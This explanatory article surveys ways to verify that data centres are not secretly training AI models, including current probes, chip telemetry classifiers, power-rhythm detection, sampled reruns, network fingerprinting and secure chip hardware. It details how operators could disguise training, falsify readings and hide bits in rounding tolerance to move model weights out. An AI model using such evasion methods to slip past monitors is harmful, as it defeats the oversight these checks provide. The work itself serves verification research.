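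The verifier also needs to supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. With a reference from a single session, the check flagged 29% of the same work when it ran on other days. Even with a good reference, the scores for declared and undeclared work overlapped slightly. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

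### Teaching a program to recognise training

The alternative is to show a program many examples of training and other work so that it learns the difference. The verifier can then leave harmless undeclared work alone. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with a current probe and identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that the program had not seen. Their most effective disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but adding a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

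Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the program to recognise them. The program averaged about 95% on most kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but detection was only 43% to 87% for the hardest ones, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the program.

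Their most encouraging result is that the program detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on multi-chip servers with up to eight chips, apparently because the traffic between chips provides extra clues. This case matters more than a single chip because large training runs need many chips. But the readings come from the chip itself, and an operator who controls its software could falsify them. The result therefore depends on secure hardware that nobody has yet built for this purpose, whereas a verifier can own and seal an electrical current probe.

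A program that works well on one set of chips may also fail on another. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program on his own recordings. The version trained on disguised examples caught every run of one disguised type, but also labelled all prompt reading as training. The other version rarely mislabelled prompt reading but missed one disguised run entirely. Differences in equipment may not explain all of this, since Kimpson reached only about 91% accuracy when he repeated the original test on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data.

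### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but a large data centre may have 100,000:

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

If an inspector took ten minutes to investigate each alarm, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. The telemetry program has a similar problem because it wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. At that rate, it would be wrongly flagging around 3,000 chips at any moment.

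The figure of 11,000 is only an illustration, because Kimpson's test was too short to establish the true rate. The one alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time. He monitored declared answer generation for less than half an hour and saw no alarms, which is consistent with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. At that upper limit, 100,000 busy chips would produce 630,000 alarms an hour.

Limiting a data centre of 100,000 chips to one false alarm a day means that each chip can raise one only every 274 years on average. A verifier could still test for such a low rate. If about 820 chip-years of honest work produced no false alarms, the verifier could be 95% confident that the rate was low enough. The whole data centre would complete that much work in three days, while a sample of 1,000 chips would need 300 days.

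Counting alarms across a group of chips would allow a much lower false-alarm rate. Kimpson's upper estimate is that an idle chip spends 0.1% of its time in false alarm. In a group of 1,000 idle chips, one would be in alarm at any moment on average, and if the chips were independent, the chance of ten or more at once would be around 1 in 10 million. A hidden training run on the group would set off alarms on nearly all the chips. However, chips in a data centre are not fully independent. One software update could change the current of every chip at once and set off a false alarm for the whole group.

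### One meter for a data centre

Another way to avoid 100,000 alarms is to measure the power use of the whole building or of a row of machines. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provided one in October, but only for simulated data. Companies treat measurements of whole data centres as proprietary.

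The method relies on the rhythm of training. In each step, the chips compute at high power and then use less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats roughly once a second. Requests from users arrive irregularly and create no such rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts, so the program divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second slices and looks for a frequency that stands out in each slice and changes only slowly. It gives each possible path through the slices the score

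V = (total contrast along the path − total jumps along the path) / number of slices

Contrast measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in its slice. Jumps are changes in frequency between slices, counted in steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. A high V for the best path suggests training.

In the simulation, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so an ordinary electricity meter that records totals every 15 minutes would be too slow. Equipment that smooths the building's load for the power grid can also remove the rhythm, in which case the verifier needs a meter between that equipment and the chips.

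A data centre has 288 five-minute windows a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day for an honest operator. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's windows into one verdict, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but the daily verdict still caught 87% of the disguised runs. Nearly all the rest would have escaped even if the verifier had watched for longer.

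In an experiment with a small model, training with that disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same quality. At that rate, a run that would take 10,000 H100s 29 days would take 56 days. Few governments would accept such a slowdown for a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection. But an operator who knows how the detector works may have better odds, because it could simulate its own run in advance to find out whether the detector would catch it.

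The simulated inference also comes from the researchers' own model, which they did not check against real measurements. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents, could trigger false alarms. If the agreement allows small training runs, the meter may detect their rhythm too, without showing whether they exceed the limit.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place, given a record of power use. The power record alone sets only a weak limit. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work to learn how much power it needs.

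### Rerunning a sample of the work

The operator records each request, the answer and the settings so that the calculation can be rerun. It also sends the verifier a hash of each record at the time, so that it can't change the record later without being detected. The verifier then picks records at random, the operator supplies them, and a trusted computer repeats the calculations.

The formula for random server inspections also works for records. If a fraction f of the records are false and the verifier picks n independently at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n, because (1 − f)^n is the chance that all n are genuine.

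If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of detecting at least one false record. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 checks are as effective for a billion records as for a million. Detecting a smaller fraction takes more checks. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates what this would cost. Checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at 2 operations per parameter, takes

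2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP

Three ordinary server processors could do this in a day. A method that also imitates the chips' exact rounding would need at least ten times as many. If the verifier checked ten times as many requests and each was 100,000 tokens long, it would need several thousand processors, still a small number compared with a large data centre.

### Why reruns give slightly different answers

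The formula assumes that a rerun always reveals a false record, but reruns of honestly recorded computations often differ slightly from the original. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

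An AI chip splits each long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it processes together. A verifier who doesn't know these details has to accept small differences in the results, and a dishonest operator can exploit that tolerance.

Cankaya showed in June 2026 that the differences are mostly predictable. When he kept the chip type, software, weight format and other conditions the same, ordinary inference software produced bit-for-bit identical results, even on two separate chips. The main exception was software in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which he found only with some models that have compressed weights.

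He also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on part of a model with 4 billion parameters, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. A verifier could therefore check an answer without owning the same chips, provided the operator records:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divides the model among chips
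- the software versions
- the number of requests that the chips process together at each step

With exact matching, a rerun either passes or fails. Rounding can even help the verifier, because an unreported change to the software or an extra request in the group may change the last digits of an answer. But when the chips read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests made no difference to the results, so the last digits would not have revealed an extra request.

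These results cover inference on Nvidia chips. Cankaya did not test training, which more often uses software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek reports that its V4 models use fully repeatable calculations with little loss of speed, so developers can probably avoid this problem if an agreement requires it.

Training is also difficult to check, because repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that divides the calculation into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. The operator records the state of the model only at the edges of each block and commits to hashes of those states. The verifier picks blocks at random and reruns them in a trusted execution environment on the operator's premises, so the weights never leave. The system accepts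 small rounding differences. Its designers intended it for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, and a government would be a much more capable opponent than a dishonest cloud company.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun. It proves mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything about its inputs. But Jin and colleagues cite proving times of up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 600-token answer would take about six days.

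Even an exact rerun can check only the records that the operator provides. If the operator trains a model without recording it, the sample contains no trace of that training. The verifier therefore needs other evidence that the records are complete.

### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data and show that the declared work explains it. A separate sealed facility does the checking, so the verifier never reads customers' messages.

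Each side would normally worry that the other had tampered with such a device. The operator might hide messages in the traffic, and the verifier might copy more than the hashes. To address this, the design uses a simple glass component with no processor to split the light in the optical fibres. Each side gets its own copy of the signals and can check what the other side's equipment is doing. Where the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can hide messages in them.

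The device is meant to stop the operator from sending a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but it cannot detect the training itself. Inspectors would still have to make sure nobody carried a disk out or installed another connection. An operator could also use the model inside the data centre and send out only a short result, which is much harder to prevent.

Some information can also leak through the answers themselves. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

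200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in a little over two days. This assumes the worst case, where the operator controls every answer and all the chips are fully busy. Exact reruns would close most of this gap, so network records depend on recomputation almost as much as the reverse.

Nobody has built the device. A software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Specialised equipment already performs similar tasks at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave the traffic between chips inside the data centre for later work. Recording that traffic could provide more direct evidence of training, because the chips must exchange results after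 every step.

### Chips that report on their own work

Secure hardware could show an inspector more directly what a chip is computing. A chip with a trusted execution environment can sign an attestation that identifies the program it is running, and the inspector can check this against a list of approved inference programs without seeing customers' data. But the attestation is useful only if the approved programs can't also train a model, and if every chip in the data centre has to provide one.

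Protected environments work better on one machine than across a cluster. Large models exceed the protected memory of a single machine, and companies run them on many chips that may not all support the same protection. Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to train a large model entirely inside protected environments, so their system uses them only to check samples.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a more ambitious proposal. A second processor would sit next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor every instruction and all data going in and out. It could count operations, report a training run or refuse to continue one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with two other designs:

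| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors the chip | If it fails, the whole safeguard fails, and it may slow the chip |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of small circuits each need a valid licence to keep working | The circuits are exposed across the surface of the chip |
| Existing counters | The chip reports the operations it already counts | The operator's software can reach the counters |

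Ten thousand off-switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or only 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The existing counters are the cheapest option and may be good enough for checking a cooperative cloud company, but not for checking a rival government.

None of these systems is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototypes of chips that securely measure their own computing. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread. If a serious effort began at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Most chips in use today would lack the new hardware.

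Physical tampering is a serious risk because the operator keeps the chips in its own building and has plenty of time. The practical goal is to make tampering visible, as seals do in nuclear inspections, so someone has to visit and check the seals. The manufacturer could also hide a weakness in the silicon, where a software update can't repair it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review of chip manufacturing which concluded that no single technique can rule this out against a highly capable adversary.

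Chips that need licences to run add the risk of a remote shutdown. If each licence lasted 30 days, the issuer could stop a country's chips within a month by not renewing their licences. A stolen key or a software fault could have the same effect without the issuer intending it, including on chips that hospitals or power companies rely on. A chip that only reports its work avoids most of this danger, and its report is all an inspector needs to check whether a data centre is training a model. Enforcement could then be left to people, who can make mistakes but can also reverse a decision before essential services lose their computers.

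### Evidence from single chips, servers and clusters

The evidence is strongest for single chips and small servers. Kimpson detected hidden training on one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari did so on servers with up to eight chips. Cankaya got identical results when he ran a model on one, two or four chips. Rahman and Cankaya work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft agreement would need such tools, but they have published their code so that others can test it.

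The only evidence from full clusters comes from simulations of power use and DeepSeek's report that repeatable calculations are practical at scale. None of these studies tested whether an outsider could monitor thousands of real chips while the operator tried to hide a training run. The network device and FlexHEG are still designs.

Combining the methods would make cheating harder. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, but its records account for the work of only 6,000 and its operator says the rest are idle. At 40% utilisation, the other 4,000 could complete an undeclared training run of 10^25 FLOP in 73 days. They would draw about 4 megawatts, including cooling, which a power meter would show. The operator would have to invent work to explain that power, and random reruns would probably expose the false records. If it trained the model anyway, the network device would make it harder to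 get the weights out.

All of this requires the verifier to install equipment in the data centre and protect it from the operator. A cloud company could allow this in a pilot long before two rival governments agreed to it. Running the pilot for several months on a few thousand chips doing ordinary customers' work would give the first realistic false-alarm rate. The company could also let a separate team try to hide training from the monitors.
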